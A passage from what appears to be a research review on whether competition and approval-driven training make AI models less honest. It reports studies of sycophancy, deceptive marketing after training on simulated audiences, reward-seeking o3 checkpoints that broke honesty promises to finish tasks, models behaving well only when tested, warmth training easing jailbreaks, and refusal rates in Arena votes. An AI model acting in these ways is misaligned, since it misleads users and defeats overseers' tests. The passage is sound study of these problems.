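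The theorem also assumes a very capable user. She works out how well each model would serve her, uses her chosen model in the best possible way and draws correct conclusions from its answers. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is highly stylised. Their result doesn't contradict Akerlof's, because very little quality is hidden from this user, while Akerlof assumes that buyers can't see quality.

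### One model for many users

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*) extend the theory to many users who want different things, and find that the outcome depends on whether a provider can treat each user differently. A provider whose chatbot remembers its users can do this. An open-weight model, or one that customers reach anonymously through an API, behaves the same way for everyone.

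With personalised models, every user gets nearly what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, using the information that the relevant providers share. For this to hold, each provider's interests must split into a separate part for each user, and a weighted sum of the parts that concern a given user must roughly match what she wants.

When each provider must offer the same model to everybody, the same condition can leave users uninformed. Suppose two users would both benefit from learning the truth and will otherwise choose a safe default. Provider A gains 1/4 if the first user acts on the truth and 3/4 if the second takes the default. Provider B has the same payoffs with the users swapped. Neither provider can inform one user without informing the other, so each gains 1/4 by telling the truth and 3/4 by withholding it, and both release uninformative models. If they could personalise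 their models, A would tell the first user the truth and B would tell the second.

New users can disturb the market in the same way. Existing users keep their guarantee with personalised models, whatever the new user wants, but can lose it with a shared model. In one example with a single provider, adding a second user cuts the first user's payoff from 1 to 2/3.

This is a good argument for personalisation only if users know what is good for them. In the theory, each user chooses the provider that helps her most. A user who mistakes flattery for help would give providers a reason to flatter her, and a personalised model would flatter her more effectively.

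*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) adds a third layer, the platforms that choose a model from a developer and offer it to the public. Users pick the platform that scores best for them, and platforms pick models to win market share. The paper gives an example with two equally large groups of users. One model scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, and another scores 0.85 and 0.80. With two platforms, each offers a different model, and average welfare is 0.85 because each group uses the model that suits it better. A third model then enters, both platforms switch to it, and average welfare falls to 0.84.

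A drop of 0.01 is small, but it disproves the claim that more choice of models always helps. Wei and colleagues also show when platforms are likely to converge. If a model's lead with the largest group of users is as big as the biggest difference between it and any rival in other groups, it is an equilibrium for every platform to offer that model once the largest group makes up two-thirds of users. They count users equally, whereas in Ramp's data a few businesses provide most of the revenue. If developers converge on what those businesses want, how well models serve everyone else will depend on how similar their needs are to those of the businesses. This convergence could make models more honest if the businesses test for honesty.

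### When selective checking rewards flattery

In the theories so far, users judge a model by how well it serves them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) considers a user who is unsure how reliable the model is. A company has advertised impressive results in one area, perhaps mathematics, and the user has a question about something else. The model may be less reliable on that question than the advertising suggests, but the company wants it to look as good as advertised.

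In Cheng and Reshidi's setup, the user already has a view, and the AI model combines that view with its own evidence to form a best estimate. They call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's view than that estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away. The company decides in advance how the model turns estimates into answers, much as it would in training, and agreement is not rewarded for its own sake.

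If the user checks every answer with the same probability, a weak model's best policy is to exaggerate rather than agree with the user. More reliable sources put more weight on their evidence, so their answers are further from what the user already believed. A weak model can therefore look reliable by moving its answers further from the user's belief than its evidence justifies.

Cheng and Reshidi work through a case where the advertised model would move 97% of the way from the user's view to what its evidence indicates, and the real one should move only 30%. Suppose a user expects a treatment to add 10 months of life and the model's honest estimate is 14. The paper's formulas imply that the company's best policy is to have the model report about 17.2 months if the user checks no answers, 14.8 if she checks a quarter of them, and still 14.2 if she checks them all.

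Users may, however, be more likely to check an answer that surprises them than one that fits what they already thought. Checks are bad for a weak model even when it is honest, because its estimates tend to be further from the truth. Such a model therefore does better by moving its answer slightly towards the user's view. This reduces the chance of a check in proportion to the size of the move, while the extra error a check would expose grows only with the square of the move and is negligible when the move is small. When Cheng and Reshidi let the chance of a check rise from zero for an expected answer towards a quarter for a surprising one, the best policy was sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates but still exaggerated the most surprising ones.

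The form of the question also matters. The paper contrasts its results with an older theory by Gentzkow and Shapiro, in which a source choosing between two possible answers looks better if it conforms to what the user expects. Suppose the user correctly believes that "yes" is 90% likely to be the right answer. A perfect source will say "yes" 90% of the time, but an honest source that is right 80% of the time will say it only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The less accurate source can look more like the perfect one by saying "yes" more often, even if users check every answer equally.

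The finding most relevant to commoditization is that as advertised reliability approaches perfection, sycophancy spreads to almost every answer in the range where surprise makes users check more. Record benchmark scores could have this effect if users take them as evidence that the model is as reliable at everything else. But a bigger gap between advertised and actual reliability doesn't always produce more sycophancy, because exaggeration replaces it again if the model gets bad enough at a topic while the advertised reliability stays the same.

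The theory is only weakly connected to the amount of competition. In the theory, the company wants to look reliable because it competes for users, but the equations include neither the number of rivals nor the ease of switching, so they don't predict that a price war makes models more sycophantic. There is also no evidence here that any company calculates its policy this way. Training on users' reactions might produce a similar policy without anyone intending it, though that is speculation. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that copied examples in fine-tuning data may also explain much of the behavior without any strategy.

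Cheng and Reshidi conclude that removing rewards for agreement from training wouldn't remove this incentive, and that no pattern of checking makes full honesty the best policy. Still, judging by their numbers, an auditor who checked answers at random could do some good. In the example, checking everything reduced exaggeration from 80% to 6%.

### Which assumptions could be measured

Whether competition helps or harms depends most on how well buyers detect hidden quality (s). Researchers could measure this by giving businesses two versions of a model that are equally accurate but differ in calibration, letting them use both for a month on their own work, and recording which one they keep. If businesses chose the better-calibrated version no more often than chance, s would be close to zero for calibration. The same experiment with versions that differ in needless refusals would probably give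 a much higher s, because users notice those refusals at once.

Researchers could also test whether rivals' faults cancel out by applying Collina and colleagues' weighted-average test to released models from different companies, using questions where the user holds a mistaken belief. If some models gave in to the user and others overcorrected, a weighted average could come close to the truth. If all of them leaned towards the user, no set of positive weights would remove the lean, and there would be little reason to expect competition to remove it either.

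AI companies should easily be able to observe when users check answers. They could use their records to compare how often people open a cited source or ask a follow-up question after surprising answers and after expected ones. Outsiders could run an experiment that shows participants both kinds of answer and count how often they check each kind.

A developer's concern for honesty is much harder to measure, because a company that values honesty and one that only profits from a reputation for it will usually behave alike. They would act differently when honesty lowers sales or rankings and customers can't see the benefit, but outsiders rarely learn of such decisions.

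Economic theory can't settle whether visible and hidden quality trade off against each other inside a model or improve together. Finding out requires experiments that train a model to win customers and then measure how its honesty changed.

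## Training experiments on approval, sales and agreement

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, then counted how often the models misled them. Their main finding is that success and deception rose together, but the detailed results support this much better for some tasks than for others.

### Training models to win an audience

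El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote competing pitches for it. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers, who each compared two pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose a pitch. Each customer had a short biography, and some were fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the other two tasks, the models used real candidates' biographies to write campaign statements and news articles to write social media posts.

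El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. Text feedback also trained the model to predict what each customer had thought of the pitches, which gave it information about why a pitch won. Neither method rewarded deception directly, and El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

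The trained models then wrote messages for 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The simulated audience compared these with messages from the untrained versions, and GPT-4o checked them for faults. These are the results for text feedback, which won slightly more contests on average:

| Task and fault | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages with the fault, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
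| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: unsupported figures | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: unsupported figures | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections: populist language | Llama | 4.9 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: unsupported figures | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
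| Social media: unsupported figures | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained one. El and Zou call unsupported figures "disinformation", but they test only whether a message contains numbers that the source doesn't. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. In a sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentions.

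The fault became more common in nine of the ten rows. The change was clearest in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with unsupported figures rose from about 17 in 1,024 before training to 49 afterwards. GPT-4o graded each set three times and the counts barely changed, so grading noise is unlikely to explain the increase.

### How closely deception followed success

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception comes from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised deception by 5.7%. The election figures combine a gain in Llama's vote share with faults in Qwen's statements. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method.

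The 14% rise also amounts to only about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o graded the untrained model's pitches three times, flagging 18 in one grading and 26 in each of the other two, so the difference between gradings was larger than the supposed effect of training.

In the sales experiment, rejection fine-tuning improved Qwen's win rate by less than 0.1 points, but misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. If that rise is real, better selling can't explain it, because the win rate barely changed. It could be a side effect of further training on the model's own writing. A copy trained on randomly chosen pitches would have helped to test this, but El and Zou compare their trained models only with the original models.

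They also repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. Most gains in success were larger than with the first audience. With text feedback, for example, the average sales gain was 7.4 points, up from 3.2. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but unsupported election figures didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The larger gains didn't come with more deception, which suggests that deception wasn't what won people over.

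The simulated customers predicted real preferences well in one test. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 choices, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. But like the simulated customers, these people were choosing between descriptions of products they would never receive. A real customer would find out that the watch case wasn't silicone and might return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise invented claims this way, which might reduce the problem.

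Writing advertisements with an 8-billion-parameter model is also very different from running a general assistant. Advertisements often exaggerate, so a model trained to sell has plenty of examples to draw on. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a program wants the program to work, and a developer who trained on whether customers came back a month later might reward accuracy. The experiments show, most convincingly in Qwen's social media posts, that training for approval can increase deception, but they are weak evidence that it usually does.

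### Training models to sound warm

A developer can also make a model more appealing by changing its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how a warmer tone affects a model's answers. They rewrote language models' replies from real conversations with people to sound warmer, while aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the result, the largest of which was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The training set contained only 3,667 pairs of messages, according to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

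Before warmth training, the models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Adjusted for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions.

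Warm models' error rates rose further above the originals' when the user expressed sadness (a gap of 11.9 percentage points) or stated a false belief (11 points). In the paper's example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether warmth itself was responsible:

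- **General ability.** Scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Length.** Warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. Adjusting for this reduced the effect only slightly, to 7.0 points.
- **Cold training.** Three of the models also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

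The cold models are the most informative comparison because they had the same kind of training on the same conversations. Their results largely rule out that any fine-tuning on this data would have reduced accuracy. El and Zou's experiment lacks a control like this, so the evidence that warmth reduces accuracy is stronger than the evidence that selling does.

One objection is that the researchers' definition of warm writing included validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate people is already partly learning to agree with them. A friendlier tone without the validation might reduce accuracy less, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Still, a company that wants a likeable assistant may well train for both.

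The loss may also be avoidable. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers). They reduced the problem by rewriting the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and pairing it with warm, calming replies. This suggests some of the damage comes from how developers build the data. The jailbreak finding also qualifies a reassuring result from Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals on a standard test.

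In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed two models to be warm, without further training, and saw similar but smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. When users stated false beliefs, the instruction raised error rates by up to 14 points. A business that builds a customer service bot on someone else's model and instructs it to be cheerful could therefore make it less accurate by accident.

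### Where sycophancy enters training

The warmth experiments did not use votes for training, yet the models still became more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they traced sycophancy through the training of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released versions from each major stage.

They used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user pushes back with increasingly elaborate arguments. The Perez test gives the model a user's stated opinions and measures how often its answers agree with them. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice, including posts by people an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

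These are the percentages of sycophantic answers at each stage:

| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
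| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Five of the nine scores stay level or fall between the fourth and fifth columns, where the big increases would appear if preference training were the main cause. Different kinds of sycophancy also changed differently during training. Base models gave up correct answers more often than any later version in the table, while flattering advice mostly appeared with fine-tuning.

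The earlier figure of 92% slightly understates the effect of preference training. It was the smallest share of a preference-trained model's score that was already there after fine-tuning, and it comes from Tülu 3 on the Perez test, where the score rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. A neutral model would score 50% on that test, so it makes more sense to measure the lean above 50%. On that measure, 83% of the preference-trained model's lean was there after fine-tuning. For OLMo 3, only 68% of the final model's lean was there after fine-tuning, and most of the rest came from the last stage, which used checkable rewards.

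Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing. They checked that strengthening this pattern made the models more sycophantic. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. For each model, the four datasets that activated the pattern most were all fine-tuning datasets. These tended to involve personas and words such as "glad" and "pleased", which fits the warmth experiments, although the measure may partly be detecting a cheerful tone.

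In all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data still activated the sycophancy pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. So votes may add to sycophancy, but they can't explain most of it in these models.

That leaves developers' choice of fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues point out that developers benefit from the engagement that flattery brings, while users bear most of the risk. But a cheerful dataset is poor evidence of a commercial motive. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, made both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. On these tests, the final Tülu 3 is about as sycophantic as SmolLM3, which a company made, and the final OLMo 3 is more so. A developer that isn't competing for customers can still end up with a flattering model, perhaps by copying the style of commercial models.

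Commercial models may also differ in ways that make votes matter more. The three open models learned from fixed sets of preferences, while a company with a popular chatbot can repeatedly collect users' reactions, train on them and release the new model, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update it withdrew. If users reward slightly flattering answers, each round can push the model further toward flattery. The company could also use far more preference data than the open models were trained on. Yang and colleagues' results can't rule out a much larger effect under those conditions.

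### How a reward can change something it doesn't measure

OLMo 3's late rise in agreement is surprising because checkable rewards don't depend on whether anyone likes an answer. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give one way this can happen. When training makes high-scoring answers more common, it also makes any trait those answers happen to share more common. For a trait that can be read from the answer itself, the change in one training step is

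change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait gain probability on average. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes those 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is then 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% to 55%. The formula is a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

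Soubki and colleagues tested it by training a very small model (half a billion parameters) on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%. When hints are usually right, a model that follows them usually earns the reward, so it can learn to defer to the user even though nobody rewards deference. They then measured how far a wrong hint swayed the model, and the equation closely matched the changes.

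Something similar may have happened to OLMo 3, though this is speculation. A company that trains on repeat visits or sales can also make flattery more common without rewarding it directly, as long as flattering answers bring in more visits or sales than the average answer.

### Learning to please the grader

A capable model may also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, where a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers didn't intend. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but isn't reward-hacking. Its reason for not cheating no longer applies when nobody is checking.

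Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because an honest model and one that merely expects a reward for honesty can behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies then behave differently, each following the grader described in its documents.

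The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
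| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version also broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any invented documents. Telling it that the grader wanted finished tasks therefore changed very little, which suggests it already behaved as though this were true. Customers can see a finished task more easily than a broken promise, so this is close to the trade-off that worries critics of competition.

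Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in programming style. They invented preferences about harmless matters, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, and tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference over the user's or developer's more often, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little. Training apparently made the models more sensitive to graders' preferences in particular, rather than to any preference they read about.

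A training-course participant writing as vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) applied the same method to an open model, OLMo 3, before and after its training on checkable rewards and found no such effect. OLMo 3 may have been too weak to model its grader, or its training may have been too short or too narrow. If OLMo 3 wasn't tailoring its answers to its grader, hitchhiking becomes a more plausible explanation for its late rise in agreement with users.

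*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a simple mathematical model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This could explain the difference. Large companies train on a very wide range of tasks, so results from small open models may understate the problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such hypotheses.

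Reward-seeking would also weaken independent testing, one of the main remedies for quality that buyers can't see. A tester can publish honesty scores, but a reward-seeking model that recognises the test may behave honestly only during it. Buyers would then learn little from a good score about how the model behaves in their own work.

### Approval is not the same as competition

These experiments make it credible that training a model for something people like, or for something a grader can check, can make it less honest, which is the last step of the suspected chain. The warmth experiments are the strongest evidence because of their controls. However, none of the experiments varied how much competition a developer faced. El and Zou's models competed for an audience, but the winning and losing pitches used in training came from the same model, so a monopolist that wanted more sales could run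 the same training.

An experiment on competition would need to vary the customers' alternatives. Researchers could train one model on customers who can leave for a rival and another on customers who can only stay or stop buying, with everything else the same. If the first model became less honest than the second, competition would be part of the cause. If honesty fell equally in both, the cause would be the pursuit of approval, and a less competitive market wouldn't solve the problem.

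The experiments also left out most of what a company might do to prevent the damage. El and Zou added no penalty for false claims, Ibrahim and colleagues didn't mix in examples of warm but firm corrections, and the o3 versions had no safety training. A released model may have had all three safeguards, or much more training for approval than any of these models.

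## What people vote for when they compare answers

Training a model for approval damages its honesty only if people approve of the wrong things. Votes between pairs of answers are a good way to check what people approve of, because developers can use them both to rank models and to train them. The votes can show what a developer would gain by pleasing voters, but not whether any developer tried to.

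### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024 the group that ran Arena tried to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, which didn't match many people's experience. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that presentation was part of the reason, because the ranking changed when the group adjusted for answer length and Markdown, the marks that produce headings, bold text and lists.

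Arena makes this adjustment, called style control, by adding presentation to the Bradley–Terry model. Length gets a rating of its own, just as each model does. With length as the only feature, the chance that the first answer wins becomes

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + k·x)/400))

Here d is still the gap between the two models' ratings, x is how much longer the first answer is than the second, and k is how many rating points each unit of extra length is worth. The computer estimates k along with the ratings, so a model that wins because its answers are long gets a lower rating. The first version of style control adjusted for length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

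Newer models then began to seem more emotionally expressive, and Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes a version that also counts emojis and sorts answers into five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. With these controls added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. An earlier copy of the post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, gives a coefficient of 0.2381 for length and 0.0290 for headers. If the unit is one standard deviation, as is usual in such regressions, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally good models. That advantage equals 41 rating points, more than the 26 that separated the top ten models in late November 2026. A one-unit difference in headers equals about 5 points.

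Style control can discount real quality, because a longer answer sometimes contains a step that the reader needed. It also adjusts only for what a program can count or classify, so the effect of a confident tone or a willingness to agree may remain. Because it corrects the ranking but not the votes, a developer who trained a reward model on the raw votes would still be rewarding length unless they corrected for it separately.

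Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking in which people compare answers during their chats and the interface suggests switching to the model that won. Like Arena, Scale AI adjusts for length and Markdown, and it also adjusts for loading time.

### Accuracy

Surge AI re-examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, a difference the losing answer roughly explained. Surge argues that voters skim for two seconds and then reward length, bold text and emojis.

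Surge sells evaluation by paid human workers, so it benefits if developers lose faith in a free public vote. That doesn't make its figure wrong, but Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. If every vote had a winner and the reviewers also had to pick one, coin tosses would produce 50% disagreement, so 52% would mean that Arena's votes contain no information about quality. That would be hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues, Arena's founders, which reported good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters. If ties counted, 52% would be weaker evidence against Arena's votes, because two careful people can easily disagree about whether one answer is slightly better or the two are equal.

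Arena says in its defence that it has acknowledged and measured the pull of style, and published the data and code for its correction. Surge considers this an attempt to patch a broken foundation. Surge has a point about facts, since correcting for formatting can't establish whether an answer gives the right size for a cake pan. But two examples of wrong answers winning don't show that being wrong helps. Showing that would take a large set of votes on questions with known answers, divided into those the voter could check on the spot, such as whether a piece of code runs, and those the voter couldn't. Voters can probably judge accuracy on the first kind of question but not on much of the second.

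### Agreement with the user

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tests the common theory that models flatter people because people vote for flattery. The researchers, who work at Meta, improved on earlier studies mainly by separating deserved agreement with the user from undeserved agreement.

A language model first graded each claim a user had made as valid, invalid, contested and so on. It then placed the answer on a scale from 0, for a strong challenge to the claim, to 6, for explicit validation. The main measure is a margin: how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated it for three sets of preference data:

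| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common result in every dataset, and they make the margins look smaller. Without them, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% in Community Alignment.

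Much of this preference is reasonable, because many users' claims are true. The paper also reports two kinds of mistake, agreeing with a claim that deserved correction and challenging one that didn't. In Arena, only the preferred answer wrongly agreed in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%, a difference of about 2 points. For wrongful challenges, the figures were 2.2% and 6.3%, a difference of about 4 points. So voters disliked mistaken corrections about twice as much as they liked mistaken agreement. A developer could reduce mistaken corrections without encouraging mistaken agreement, but only if the model can identify when the user is wrong.

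The margins for particular kinds of claim are less reassuring:

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid, from a user open to criticism | −3.5 | +6.7 | +4.1 |

In one of the paper's examples of a moral or interpersonal claim, a tenant plans to destroy their landlord's ratings from several fake accounts because he ignored black mould and "he deserves it". In Arena, the preference for agreement was stronger for invalid claims of this kind than for valid factual ones. It disappeared when users with invalid claims had signalled that they wanted criticism.

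The reliability of these figures depends on the grader. Three of the paper's authors labelled 299 answers, discussed their disagreements and took a majority view. The grader matched that view 92% of the time, and in all 24 mismatches it flagged wrongful agreement where the majority didn't. On another 99 answers with labels agreed by experts, it matched 93%. Two other language models, used as graders, also found positive margins in all three datasets. But any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether they tied, in only 54% to 61% of answer pairs. The figures for single categories are also less certain than the totals. The paper includes any category with more than 100 comparisons, and one just above that size would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points.

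Even so, the contrast between Arena and Community Alignment is large, and it probably has a lot to do with who voted and how. Arena voters judge answers to messages they wrote themselves, so when they reject a correction, they may be defending their own conduct. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers for a project designed to study differences in values, which may have made them more reflective.

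Language doesn't explain the difference, because the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7. But the American annotators didn't always favour agreement. They favoured it by 10.1 points for invalid factual claims and disfavoured it by 14.2 points for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. The datasets also differ in their topics and in which models wrote the answers, so the voters may not explain the whole gap.

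Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of annotators and rebalancing the data so that agreement doesn't dominate where users need correction. Several of them also helped create Community Alignment, which does well in the comparison. Still, their results suggest that a developer who trains on preferences can choose data that rewards flattery much less. They audited the votes but didn't train a model on them, so we don't know how much sycophancy each dataset would produce. The small margins fit Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training adds relatively little to what fine-tuning has already instilled.

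### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in all, that varied only whether an AI took the user's side in a dispute. In the first, participants read about a quarrel and imagined being the person whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either endorsed that person's behaviour or sided with the community. In the second, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

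After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The written answers had larger effects, of 62% and 28%. Participants in both experiments still rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again.

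The sycophantic model in the live experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 released models posts whose writers an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and in 51% of cases the models told the writer they were not at fault. A developer who made its model franker than these might therefore get somewhat worse ratings.

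Participants gave these ratings right after a single conversation, however, before following the advice could have harmed a friendship. Each participant also used only one kind of model. Someone comparing both answers might notice that one left out the other person's point of view, which the sycophantic model did significantly more often.

People who liked the flattering answers may still have sincerely wanted the truth. Endorsing honesty in an opinion survey is easy, but these participants had to judge advice about their own quarrel without knowing what an impartial adviser would have told them. A survey asking whether people want truthful AI would therefore poorly predict which model they go back to. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies explicitly measured how people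 perceive it. If people fail to recognise flattery, an independent tester who exposed it could change what they choose, but publishing the scores would do much less if they recognise it and like it anyway.

Assistants that remember their users may make the problem worse. In another part of the Meta study, 14 models replied to 3,298 messages in which invented users made claims that didn't deserve simple agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were apparently responding to who the user was. Real profiles are vaguer than these invented ones, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect a smaller effect in practice.

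Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately between 0.2% of the time, again for Claude 4.6 Opus, and 48%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader was itself a Gemini model, which might have shifted the figures but is very unlikely to explain so wide a gap. These companies compete for many of the same customers, so competition evidently leaves developers a good deal of choice in how readily their models agree.

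### Refusals

Voters penalize refusals much more than disagreement. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 Arena comparisons with a single user message. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand, then sorted the rest with a classifier trained on those labels, which was right 88% of the time. The categories included ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, and technical refusals, which cite the model's own limits, such as having no access to today's gold price. Disclaimers mention such a concern but still attempt an answer.

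| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
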